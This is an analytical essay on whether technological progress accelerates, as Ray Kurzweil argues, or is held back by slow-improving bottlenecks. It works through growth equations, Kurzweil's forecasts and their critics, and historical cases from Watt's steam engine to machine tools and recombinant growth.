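# Does progress in one technology speed up others, or does the slowest link set the pace?

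## What it means for progress to speed up or be held back

Technologies depend on one another. Engineers design new chips on computers that run on older chips, and biologists could study bacteria only after lens makers gave them microscopes. The American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil generalized from cases like these, arguing that each advance supplies better tools for the next, so technology as a whole speeds up. Many economists also start from this dependence but conclude that if a product or an economy needs many parts, the parts that improve slowly set the pace for the whole. This matters for AI forecasts because the two views imply very different dates for a large acceleration in economic growth.

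Computing since the 1970s seems to support both views. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) estimates that, after inflation, a standard unit of computing power cost about 4.3 million times as much on the typical machine of the 1970s as on the typical machine of 2000–2006. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) tracks chip prices and performance to 2022. Its rates imply that computing power per dollar rose a further tenfold or so after 2005 for ordinary processors, and roughly 70-fold for graphics processors, the chips that now run most AI. Combining the two estimates is imprecise, since one covers whole computers and the other covers chips, but multiplying them gives a total gain of between 40 million and 300 million times, or very roughly 100 million. That is about 45% a year for half a century. Epoch AI, a research group that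 tracks AI trends, finds that AI chips were still gaining about 49% a year in performance per dollar from 2023 to 2025.

By comparison, US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). That rate multiplies income by about 2.7 in fifty years. Anyone who expected cheap computing to speed up everything else would have expected much faster growth. Coyle and Hampton conclude that computing power is not what limits productivity. They attribute the difficulty to the other investments and the reorganisation that firms need before computers make them more productive.

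Computing may have contributed to growth even though the growth rate held steady at 2%. Jones raises the possibility that electricity, semiconductors and the internet kept growth from slowing down. Without the microchip, growth in the United States might have dropped to 1%, though nobody can observe that case. The steady 2% is still evidence against the idea that very fast progress in one important technology is enough to raise the growth rate of a whole economy.

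### The two claims and their vocabulary

Both sides agree that technologies help one another. For Kurzweil's side to be right, that help must also be large enough, as it passes between fields and back, to keep raising the growth rate of technology as a whole. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of this claim that economists can test. In its model, growth explodes if the feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. These loops run through technology and through the money that higher output makes available for research.

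The economists claim that overall growth depends on many different inputs, and that plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. They conclude that overall growth stays close to the growth of the slow inputs, however fast the others grow.

A *spillover* is a gain in one technology that makes research in another more productive. For example, a precise digital scale lets a baker compare recipes that were previously too similar to tell apart, and so find better bread sooner. A *feedback loop* forms when a spillover eventually speeds up progress in the field it came from. Better chips run better design software, which engineers use to design better chips.

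A *bottleneck*, or weak link, is a lagging part or task that limits what the whole can achieve. If a bakery can knead dough for 300 loaves an hour but bake only 60, a faster mixer won't produce more bread. *Diminishing returns to research* means that each further improvement of the same percentage takes more effort than the last. A new runner may cut a marathon time from five hours to four, a 20% improvement, with a few months of training. Another 20%, down to three hours and twelve minutes, may take years.

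Whether a lagging part becomes a bottleneck depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Formally, it is the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. For left and right shoes it is zero, because ten left shoes and four right shoes make four pairs, and a thousand more left shoes add none. For butter and margarine it is well above 1 for most cooks, who switch when one gets cheaper. The dividing line is 1, below which plenty of one input cannot make up for a shortage of another. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) assumes an elasticity below 1 between tasks in its model of the economy, so even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite.

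Economists usually measure an economy's technical progress by *total factor productivity* (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If two bakers with one oven go from 100 loaves a day to 110 by finding a better schedule, their TFP rises by 10%. If they get the extra loaves by buying a second oven, much of the gain comes from added capital, so TFP rises by less or not at all.

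### Three kinds of speeding up

People use "acceleration" to mean at least three different things, and much of the argument about technology and growth comes from confusing them.

Faster progress can mean a one-time gain. Software makes up about 2% of US output, and Jones calculates that unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. That equals about one year of ordinary growth, after which the economy grows at its old rate from a slightly higher level. Faster progress can also mean a higher steady growth rate, which widens the lead over the old path every year, or a growth rate that itself keeps rising.

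Each row of the table shows a different growth path for an economy that starts with an income of 100. In the last row, growth begins at 2% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point every year.

| Path | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 2% growth | 122 | 269 | 724 |
| One-time gain of 2%, then 2% growth | 124 | 275 | 739 |
| Steady 3% growth | 134 | 438 | 1,922 |
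| Growth rate rising from 2% by 0.1 points a year | 127 | 878 | about 80,000 |

After ten years, the economy with the rising growth rate is still behind the one growing at a steady 3%. Anyone comparing the two on a decade of income data would rank them wrongly, and recessions and recoveries might hide the difference altogether. So a jump in output after a new technology arrives is weak evidence for Kurzweil's claim. Stronger evidence would be a growth rate that keeps rising after the initial boost is over.

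### One equation for growth

Much of the mathematics of this dispute comes down to a single equation:

dS/dt = S^(1−b)

Here S is the level of a technology (how fast a chip is, say, or how much output a given amount of labour and capital yields) and dS/dt is how much S increases per unit of time. Dividing both sides by S gives the percentage growth rate, which is S^(−b). The parameter b measures how much harder or easier progress gets as the technology improves. As S rises, the growth rate falls if b is above 0, stays constant if b is 0 (which is exponential growth), and rises if b is below 0.

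To illustrate the difference with numbers, suppose S starts at 1 and we count time in units of 50 years, so that growth begins at 2% a year in all three cases.

| | b = 1 | b = 0 | b = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate when S = 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Growth rate when S = 2 | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Growth rate when S = 4 | 0.5% | 2% | 8% |
| Years until S = 2 | 50 | 35 | 25 |
| Years until S = 4 | 150 | 69 | 37.5 |
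| Years until S = 8 | 350 | 104 | 43.75 |

With b = 1, the technology gains the same absolute amount every year, so its percentage growth rate falls. With b = 0, each doubling takes 35 years. With b = −1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before: 25 years, then 12.5, then 6.25, and so on. All the doublings together take 50 years, so the equation reaches infinity at year 50. Economists call this *explosive* or *hyperbolic* growth.

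Growth speeds up when doubling a system's inputs more than doubles its output, if the system reinvests the same share each time. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) illustrates this with a system that puts a tenth of its output back in. With 200 units of input, it makes 20 units of output and puts back 2, so its inputs grow by 1%. With 400 units of input, if it makes 40 units of output, it puts back 4, and growth is still 1%. If it makes 80, it puts back 8, and growth rises to 2%. The paper's real-world example is world population, which took roughly 1,100 years to double from 200 million, then 660 years to double again, then 140, 60 and 40, because more people meant more people inventing better ways to grow food. Population growth has slowed since the 1960s.

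The equation holds research effort fixed, which affects how we should interpret the history of computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same condition in terms of an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. (This is different from the elasticity of substitution.) The elasticity of new improvements with respect to the existing level of technology equals 1 − b, and the paper reports that it is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors. So b is above 0 even for chips, and chipmakers kept up their steady exponential pace by putting ever more effort into research. The 100 million-fold gain therefore does not prove that progress in computing feeds on itself strongly enough to speed up without additional research effort.

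Feedback loops can change the sign of b. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along each loop and add up the results. Suppose that making algorithms 1% better directly speeds up further improvements by 0.6%. Then b is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and progress slows. Suppose also that the better algorithms make AI systems 1% more capable, which speeds up research by another 0.5%. The total is now 1.1, so b is 1 − 1.1 = −0.1, and progress accelerates. These figures are invented, but the same calculation with measured elasticities determines whether progress slows or accelerates.

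Two people can agree that a process is explosive in the mathematical sense and still disagree by centuries about when it will matter, because the timing depends on the size of b and the initial growth rate. Starting from S = 1, the equation reaches infinity after a time of 1/(|b| × initial growth rate). With b = −0.1 and initial growth of 2% a year, that takes 500 years, and the first doubling of S raises growth only from 2% to about 2.14%. With the same b and an initial continuous growth rate of 100% a year, it takes ten years.

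The value of b can also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues allow for growth spurts, in which a loop is strong enough to accelerate for a while and then weakens because it runs short of human judgement, data, or computing power for experiments. In the equation, a bottleneck pushes b back up as the fast parts get further ahead of the slow ones.

The infinity is a feature of the model, and the philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite (Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). A hyperbola may still fit some stretch of the path better than an exponential does, before physical or practical limits flatten the curve. Ord also shows that reaching infinity at a finite date depends on the form of the equation. Because the equation uses a power of S, any growth faster than exponential must reach infinity at a finite date.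 If S × log S replaces the power, the growth rate still rises without limit, but slowly enough (S has to be squared for the rate to double) that S is finite at every date. The economy in the last row of the income table also has a growth rate that rises forever and an income that never becomes infinite.

### Why the claims are not strict opposites

If technology B depends on technology A, progress in A helps B and a delay in A holds B back. The same link produces both effects, and which one we see depends on whether A is ahead or behind.

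Batteries would have looked like a weak link in the 1980s and a source of spillovers in the 2010s. *Bottlenecks* (Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, 2023) describes how poor rechargeable batteries limited electric vehicles while electronics advanced quickly. Those advances were part of what made batteries the bottleneck, because a better battery is of little use until the rest of the machine is good enough to use it. Lithium-ion cells then largely removed the limit, and they also made possible products that few people had been waiting for, such as camera drones.

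Formal models also show progress both speeding up and being held back. Jones and Tonetti's paper on weak links includes a loop in which automation yields new ideas and new ideas yield more automation. Growth in their simulations accelerates, but slowly, because people still perform some of the tasks and improve slowly. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously each takes such constraints.

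The remaining dispute is about quantities. The first is how much a 1% gain in one technology adds to the pace of research in another. If the typical figure is tiny, the loops never overcome diminishing returns, and Kurzweil's side is wrong even in a world without bottlenecks. The second is how easily people can work around a lagging part, which the elasticity of substitution measures. The closer the case is to left and right shoes, the less a fast-moving technology can do alone. The third is how long the lag lasts, which may not be long. Jones observes that computers invert matrices almost instantly, but a person must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If that stays true for fifty years, even enormous gains in computing will leave growth on its 2% trend. If machines take over those decisions within five years, the record since 1970 is a poor guide to future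 growth.

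## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that people underestimate future technology because they assume the pace of the last few years will continue. They make this mistake because any short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. He thinks technology has improved exponentially since people began making tools, and he treats it as a continuation of biological evolution, which in his view also sped up.

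Kurzweil's explanation begins with better tools, as in the feedback loop between chips and design software. Success also attracts resources. As computers do more for the money, companies and governments spend more on improving them, which creates a second feedback loop. Kurzweil accepts that progress within any one approach, which he calls a *paradigm*, follows an S-curve: slow at first, then fast, then flat as it nears a limit. But he expects engineers to find another approach at that point, so that growth resumes.

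Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of how much computing speed $1,000 would buy, based on 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The machines span five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the last of these. He calculates that the growth rate itself rose, with speed per dollar doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000.

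### A model of computing

Kurzweil backs the argument with a small model. V is the power of computers per dollar, and W is what people know about designing and building them. Computers improve in proportion to knowledge, and better computers let people add to knowledge proportionally faster:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

The c's are constants. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge grows exponentially at the constant rate c₁c₂. This is the case b = 0 of the growth equation in the previous section.

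To get a rising growth rate, Kurzweil brings in N, the money people spend on computation, and assumes that it grows exponentially:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV = (c₁c₂N)W

The growth rate of knowledge is now c₁c₂N, so it doubles whenever spending doubles. The solution is W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)], where W₀ is another constant. This is one exponential inside another, which Kurzweil calls *double-exponential* growth.

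These equations follow *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The 2001 essay has an algebra error at the end. Its final formula simplifies to a constant raised to a multiple of t², which would make the growth rate rise only linearly.

A double exponential is finite at every date. In the appendix, Kurzweil notes that knowledge would reach infinity at a finite date if its growth rate were proportional to its square, but he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. His "Singularity" is therefore a period of change too fast for unaided people to follow, rather than explosive growth in the mathematical sense. He dates it to about 2045, when he says people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with machines (quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace*, 2025).

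### What the model assumes

Kurzweil assumes that research never gets harder. He calls this assumption conservative because innovations multiply one another's effects. For example, a better circuit and a better processor layout each raise speed by some percentage of its current level. Innovations may multiply in this way, but that doesn't show how much work the next one will take. Cunningham and colleagues reported that chipmakers have needed more and more work for each innovation.

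Even mildly diminishing returns change the result greatly. In the table, knowledge starts at 1 and initially grows by 10% a year, compounded continuously. The value b = 0.2 is an illustration of mildly diminishing returns.

| | Spending fixed, b = 0 | Spending doubles every decade, b = 0 | Spending doubles every decade, b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge after 10 years | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Knowledge after 20 years | 7.4 | 76 | 23 |
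| Knowledge after 30 years | 20 | 24,000 | 250 |
| Growth rate after 30 years | 10% | 80% | 26% |
| Growth rate in the long run | 10% | rises without limit | levels off near 35% |

In the last column, the growth rate approaches that of spending (about 7% a year) divided by b. So any b above 0 eventually turns the double exponential back into an ordinary exponential, which lasts only as long as spending keeps growing exponentially. Kurzweil's equations don't explain why spending would keep growing that way. He describes success attracting money, but in his equations spending (N) rises over time whether or not computers improve.

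The model also covers only computing. W is knowledge about building computers, and the equations have no variable for medicine, farming or construction. Even if every assumption held, the model would imply only that progress in computing speeds up, so Kurzweil needs a further argument to extend the conclusion to technology as a whole. Computing improved enormously after 1970, while US income per person stayed on its 2% trend.

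### How other fields are supposed to join in

Kurzweil argues that other fields turn into information technologies. In 2001 he said the law applies to all technology but is easiest to measure in fields that handle information, and he gave DNA sequencing, data storage and communications as examples. When the Human Genome Project began, critics calculated that it would take thousands of years at the sequencing speeds of the time. Biologists finished slightly ahead of their fifteen-year schedule because sequencing got faster while they worked.

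In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil states more explicitly that the law applies to technologies that help people gather, store, process and send information, because these make innovation easier. AI then extends the law to more technologies, since researchers can simulate more of what they used to test by hand.

Kurzweil's argument is convincing for the part of a field's work that is handling information, but other parts may set the pace. Passenger jets fly no faster than they did in the 1960s, although engineers now design them on vastly better computers. Sequencing a genome is cheap, but a drug trial still takes years, which is why a later section uses medicine as a test. The argument gives a reason to expect large spillovers from computing, but it does not show that they are large enough, in enough fields, to speed up technology as a whole.

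### Twenty thousand years of progress

The essay's best-known figures concern the overall pace of progress, which Kurzweil estimated doubles every decade. From this he concluded that the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate, and that its first 25 years would contain a century's worth.

If the pace doubles every ten years, the progress made in T years is (10/ln 2) × (2^(T/10) − 1), measured in years of progress at the starting rate. That is about 14,800 years for the whole century and 67 for its first quarter. Kurzweil adds in parentheses that "the rate of acceleration is itself growing exponentially", which would shorten the doubling time over the century, but he doesn't say by how much. For the century's total to reach 20,000 years, the doubling time only has to fall from ten years to about nine by 2100. For the first 25 years to contain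 a century of progress, it has to fall to about five years by 2025, and if it kept shrinking that way, the century's total would be vastly larger than 20,000 years.

A simpler way to get both numbers is to count each decade at the rate it reaches at its end. The first ten years then yield 20 years of progress, the next ten yield 40, and the five after that yield another 40, for a total of 100. The same method gives 20,460 for the century. Kurzweil doesn't show his working, so this is a guess, but it would explain the excess, because the pace reaches those levels only at the end of each decade.

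A later version of the claim holds up better. In *Appendix L*, Bess recounts it as saying that the achievements of the whole twentieth century would have taken 20 years at the pace of 2000, and that the world would match them in 14 years and then again in another seven. If the rate of progress doubled every ten years, those two periods would be 12.5 and 6.6 years.

These corrections matter little to the argument, since 14,800 years of progress would be as startling as 20,000. The larger problem is that a "year of progress" has no unit, so nobody can check whether the first quarter of the century held 67 of them. Kurzweil did make one version of the claim that people can check, which is that the underlying rate of economic growth would keep doubling about every decade. Starting from 3.5% a year, which he gives as the Federal Reserve's view of the highest safe rate, growth would now be about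 20%.

### How the dated forecasts turned out

Kurzweil fitted a double exponential to his data on twentieth-century machines and extended it. On that curve, speed per dollar doubles about every 14 months in 2000 and every 10 or 11 months by 2026. Epoch AI found growth of 49% a year for recent AI chips, which means a doubling about every 21 months. From 2005 to 2022 the curve rises 100,000-fold, while Coyle and Hampton's rates imply gains of tenfold to 70-fold. Kurzweil's own data come closer to the curve, but even on those data, according to *Halfway to the Singularity*, computing per $1,000 in 2023 was about a hundredth of the forecast. At 49% a year, it would reach the level forecast for 2023 in about 2035.

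| Forecast in the 2001 essay | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A supercomputer reaches the brain's raw speed (by Kurzweil's estimate, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second) by 2010 | About two years late: IBM's Sequoia had that peak speed in 2012 |
| $1,000 buys the same speed around 2023 | About a hundred times too little in 2023 |
| Computers read and understand documents by the 2010s | Right to within a few years |
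| Glasses and contact lenses give full visual immersion by 2010 | Wrong |
| Robots the size of blood cells can scan the brain from inside by about 2030 | Not yet due, but nothing close to it exists |
| Economic growth doubles its rate about every decade | Wrong |

Kurzweil's idea that a new paradigm replaces an exhausted one held up better than his growth curve. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over. Instead, improvement in ordinary processors slowed, while graphics processors, which do many calculations at once, continued to improve faster. Engineers did find another approach, but growth did not resume at the higher rate that Kurzweil's curve requires.

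### Milestones and S-curves

Kurzweil has measurements for computing, but for the longer history from the first cells to the Internet he relies on lists of important events, which get closer together towards the present. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis collected the data behind one of the central charts in *The Singularity Is Near* and later became one of the book's sharpest critics.

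Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, acknowledges that the data are weak. He grouped 302 events from about a dozen independent lists and a few others into 28 milestones. One list came without dates, so he added them himself. Another consisted of his own guesses, and a third was an assignment a biology professor posted for a class.

Modis turned the dates into a measure of change by assuming that all 28 milestones are equally important, and that importance equals the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. A shorter gap then means a bigger change by definition, so anyone who includes a larger number of recent events will find faster change. The gaps in his series, starting from the Renaissance, are 316, 123, 50 and 45 years, so most of the acceleration had disappeared by the last step.

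The same pattern could appear because recent events stand out in memory. Modis recalls being told that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet. He suggests that this effect alone could explain the crowding, in which case people in any century would seem to be approaching a singularity.

One reply is that lists from different disciplines agree, and that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov found a similar pattern with a list he drew up independently. This helps against the charge that Kurzweil picked his events to fit, but it doesn't answer the objection about memory, because all the compilers were looking back from roughly the same date. Modis (2025) offers a better reply to his own objection in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*. People probably don't forget the most important events. His curves also depend mainly on the six milestones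 since the Renaissance, a period recent enough for the record to be fairly complete, though six points are very few to base a law of history on.

Other measures suggest that innovation has slowed. The physicist Jonathan Huebner, mentioned in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, concluded that it peaked in 1873 or 1916, depending on the measure.

Modis also fitted curves to the 28 milestones to forecast the next ones. An exponential put the next five in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with infinite change soon afterwards. An S-curve fitted about as well and put the next two in 2033 and 2078. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) judged that none of the five had occurred and took this as evidence against Kurzweil. A year later he decided that the emergence of AI in 2023 was a milestone comparable to the Internet. That was ten years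 earlier than his S-curve forecast and fourteen years later than the first date on the exponential. He now expects the next milestone around 2050. It is hard to give this test much weight because Modis also decides which events count as milestones.

Modis also objects more broadly that natural growth always ends in an S-curve. Kurzweil answers that a new S-curve follows the old one, and Modis replies that the whole series has a ceiling. Kurzweil doesn't really deny this, but he places the physical limits of computing beyond this century. So the two disagree about when growth will level off, and Modis has a poor record of predicting that. He thought Internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, but it is now above 90%. He also expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow less than eightfold from its 2012 level. Intel's Poulson, the newest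 chip he considered, had 3.1 billion transistors, while Nvidia's H100 graphics processor, released in 2022, has 80 billion.

### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves accepted that computers might keep getting faster but objected that human-level AI also needs software. They thought people would need a deep scientific understanding of the brain before they could write it.

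AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) describes three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. Copying still requires understanding, because even a perfect scan is useless to someone who doesn't know how the parts behave. Allen and Greaves saw no sign that either brain science or AI research was improving exponentially. Brain science advances irregularly, with occasional discoveries such as the brain's ability to rewire itself.

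Allen and Greaves also gave a reason to expect the work to get harder, which they called the *complexity brake*. The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need to take the next step. A computer's memory consists of billions of identical transistors, whereas evolution has shaped each structure in the brain for its own job. The economist Arnold Kling thinks the same is true of other subjects, and names cancer and macroeconomics in *The Complexity Brake*. In the growth equation, the complexity brake would make b greater than 0, and perhaps large, whereas Kurzweil's model assumes that research never gets harder. But Allen and Greaves had no measurements to compare with Kurzweil's curves, and AI Impacts notes that without a measure of progress it is hard to tell whether slow progress would miss a particular date.

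In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that his critics had cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his book, though the essay already contains his main argument about the brain's complexity. He argues that the genome holds about a billion bytes, most of them redundant, which leaves roughly 100 million bytes for the brain's initial design. That is too little to specify each structure separately, so the brain must repeat a modest number of patterns many times. He also cited a working model of part of the human auditory system, which needed far less computation than simulating every neuron in that part would.

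The genome's size does limit how much detail evolution could have put into the brain's design. But even short instructions can be very hard to infer from what they produce, and cells carry out the genome's instructions using chemistry that it doesn't specify. Kurzweil himself says that a brain's complexity grows more than ten-million-fold as a person learns about the world.

Developers built capable AI by training large neural networks on text, images and code. By late 2026 these systems do a great deal of difficult intellectual work, including programming and mathematics. Building them did not require a prior scientific theory of human cognition, so the central premise of Allen and Greaves was wrong. Researchers still understand only part of how the networks themselves work. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, had objected within days that people can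 model systems they do not understand, though he was thinking of scanned brains.

Kurzweil also called copying the brain's design the most compelling route to AI, but AI did not develop that way. He listed another possibility, neural networks that learn by reading what people have written, which is much closer to what happened. His forecast that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a human can has three years left, and it no longer looks eccentric.

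AI has kept close to Kurzweil's schedule even though computing per dollar fell a hundredfold short of his forecast, partly because developers spent far more on each system than anyone did in 2001. This is the second loop in his argument, in which success attracts money, and it has been stronger than many critics expected. Much of the recent pace therefore comes from growing effort. If AI research has diminishing returns, as chip research does, progress will slow when spending stops growing, unless AI systems can supply the extra effort themselves.

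## How technologies help and hold back one another: historical cases

Kurzweil's curves show that technologies improved, but they don't show how an advance in one field reaches another. Historians have traced this for a handful of inventions. People got a better tool, borrowed a technique from another trade, combined two old ideas, or rebuilt their work around a technology like electricity that nearly every industry could use. In most cases they also had to wait, often for decades, because one part wasn't good enough yet.

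### A better tool: Wilkinson's boring machine

In 1765 James Watt, a Glasgow instrument maker, worked out how to build a steam engine that needed far less coal. The engines of the time, which Thomas Newcomen had introduced in 1712 to pump water out of mines, heated and cooled the same cylinder at every stroke. Watt's design kept the cylinder hot and condensed the steam in a separate vessel.

Newcomen's steam engine had worked well enough with a loosely fitting piston, but Watt's needed one that fitted closely along the whole length of the cylinder, and nobody could bore a large cylinder that accurately. For his first engine, Watt hammered a tin cylinder into shape against a block of hard wood and stuffed the gaps with felt, paper and oiled rags, according to a history that the economist Nathan Rosenberg (1969) quotes in *The Direction of Technological Change*.

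The solution came from cannon making. In 1774 the ironmaster John Wilkinson patented a machine for boring cannon, and the next year he built one for engine cylinders. A stiff bar ran through the cylinder and was supported at both ends, which kept the cutting tool straight as it advanced. Watt's partner, Matthew Boulton, reported that a cylinder 50 inches across was accurate to within the thickness of an old shilling. Boulton and Watt's first commercial engines started work in 1776. Rosenberg thinks the steam engine became commercially practical only with Wilkinson's machine.

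One of those first engines blew air into Wilkinson's own blast furnace, so a better tool for shaping iron led to a better engine, which helped to make more iron. This is a kind of feedback loop, though it is much less clear that cheaper iron made the next advance in boring easier to find. The boring machine certainly ended a wait of about ten years, which was partly due to Watt's shortage of money, but it could do that only once.

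### Shared techniques: from guns to cars

Improvements in machine tools, the power-driven lathes, drills and milling machines that cut metal into shape, spread from one industry to others. Rosenberg (1963), in *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, argued that industries with very different products faced the same problems in cutting metal, which he called technological convergence. Toolmakers sold to all these industries, so a solution they developed for one customer was soon available to the rest. Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT*, applies the same idea of a shared pool of knowledge to computing.

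In the first half of the nineteenth century, American armories developed machines and gauges for making gun parts so nearly identical that a part from one gun would fit another. Sewing-machine makers then hired people who knew how to do this. The Wheeler and Wilson company built its first 2,700 or so machines by hand over three years. In 1856 it moved to a larger factory and hired three machinists from firearms companies, who introduced gauges and fixtures for making interchangeable parts. According to Financial History (2023), the company made almost 4,600 machines in 1857 and more than 174,000 in its peak year, 1872. Some of that growth came from the fast-growing market for a new product, but it would have been hard to fit so many machines together by hand.

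By the early 1890s, the toolmakers' customers were bicycle makers, who had adopted a forming tool that quickly shaped the outside of a wheel hub. Ordinary drills could not bore out the inside as fast. The solution again came from gun-making, where a drill had a channel that carried oil to its point to cool the cutting edge and wash away the chips. Manufacturers in other industries took up both tools after seeing them used to make bicycles. A few years later, car makers wanted parts made of strong, light alloy steels, which at the time could be machined precisely only with heavy grinding machines. Toolmakers had developed these machines after better abrasives became available.

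High-speed steel, an alloy for cutting tools, is an example of an advance that created a bottleneck. The engineer Frederick Taylor and his associates exhibited it in Paris in 1900. It cut hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, while the previous limit for heavy cuts was about 20. But existing machine tools could not run that fast or withstand the strain, so factories could use only part of the gain. Over the next decade toolmakers redesigned nearly all the rest of the machine, with heavier frames, stronger feeds, and gears that an operator could change by moving a lever. Some of these inventions went well beyond what the steel required and made the machines useful for new kinds of work.

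This is better evidence for Kurzweil than the story of the boring machine, because the borrowing continued for more than half a century and each industry started with better tools than the one before it. But the borrowing worked because all these firms did similar work, cutting metal, and a better milling machine did little for a field like medicine.

### Combined ideas: Weitzman's count

Borrowing a technique often means combining it with something new. Weitzman based a theory of growth on this. In his model, inventors combine two existing ideas, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. With enough effort and luck, the pair yields a useful new idea, which other inventors can then combine again. Edison tried thousands of materials as the filament of his light bulb before one worked well. The bulb could then be used in headlights and desk lamps.

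The number of possible combinations grows very fast. With A ideas there are A(A − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 ideas make 4,950. The economist Matt Clancy, in the essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, supposes that one pair in a hundred is useful. In each round in the table, researchers test every new pair and add the useful ones to their stock of ideas.

| Round | Ideas at the start | New pairs to test | Useful new ideas | Growth |
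|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 | 49% |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 | 40% |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 | 51% |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 | 89% |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 | 214% |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 | 840% |
| 7 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | 1,529,634 | about 8,700% |

By the end, each round roughly squares the number of ideas and divides the result by 200. This is like the growth Ord described with S × log S, which speeds up without limit but stays finite at every date.

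This seems to prove Kurzweil's claim only if we ignore the cost of the tests. If each test costs $1 million, the sixth round costs $1.6 trillion, which the United States could afford, but the seventh costs $153 trillion, about seven times the country's output in 2020. From then on, there are more promising pairs than anyone can try, and progress depends on how many tests people can pay for.

Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, write Weitzman's model in a form that makes the switch easy to see. Let H be the number of new combinations per year and R the spending on research, so that R/H is the spending on each combination. If π is the chance that a combination succeeds, which depends on how much researchers spend on it, then useful ideas accumulate at the rate

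dA/dt = H × π(R/H)

When the number of possible combinations, H, is very large, the spending on each one is tiny and its chance of success is nearly proportional to that spending, so π(R/H) ≈ kR/H, where k is a constant. H then cancels, leaving dA/dt ≈ kR, so adding more possible combinations doesn't speed up the growth of ideas. If society spends a fixed share of its income on research, and income grows in proportion to ideas, then ideas grow by a constant percentage each year. This corresponds to b = 0 in the growth equation from the first section.

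Weitzman concludes in *Recombinant Growth* (1998) that growth is ultimately limited more by people's ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones than by their ability to think of them. This is a useful reply to Kurzweil's argument that innovations multiply one another's effects. However strongly they do so, growth will still be steady if the capacity to develop them grows no faster than the economy.

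The result depends on the one-in-a-hundred success rate staying the same. If combinations get harder to develop, growth can slow or stop, and if they get much easier, it can explode. Charles Jones showed in 2021 that steady growth is also possible when a new idea has to beat the best existing one. Clancy's essay illustrates this with ideas whose quality follows a bell curve. An inventor needs about two tries to beat an average idea, six to beat one that is one standard deviation above average, and more than three million to beat one five standard deviations above. The supply of combinations grows fast enough to make up for this, so progress can stay exponential. But Jones assumes that people can sort through the combinations for free, and progress slows if every try costs money.

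How well people sort promising combinations of ideas from useless ones is therefore very important. If combinations can contain any number of ideas, 266 ideas allow about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could search them all, and in Clancy's account the economists Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl argue that AI will eventually be unable to either. Good inventors don't try to. The mathematician Henri Poincaré reported that sterile combinations never occurred to him. A tool that improved this judgement could speed up research for a long time, even if it searched only a small fraction of the combinations.

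None of this shows which version describes the real world. The models produce a long period of slow growth followed by a takeoff, much like world income before and after the Industrial Revolution, but so do many other models. Songyuan Teng, an economist who studies how drug makers recombine known chemical structures, notes that there is little evidence so far on whether recombination sustains growth or crowds out more original ideas.

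### Electricity and the forty-year wait

A *general-purpose technology* is one that many industries use and that prompts further invention in each. In 1995, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described how such a technology and its users can spur each other's progress. When electric motors get better, designing looms and lifts around them becomes more profitable. The new looms and lifts increase sales of motors, which gives motor makers more reason to improve their motors.

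The same loop can also start slowly. A motor maker collects only part of the benefit that a better motor brings its customers, and the customers collect only part of the benefit that their inventions bring the motor maker and one another. Each side therefore invests less, and later, than would be best for the whole group.

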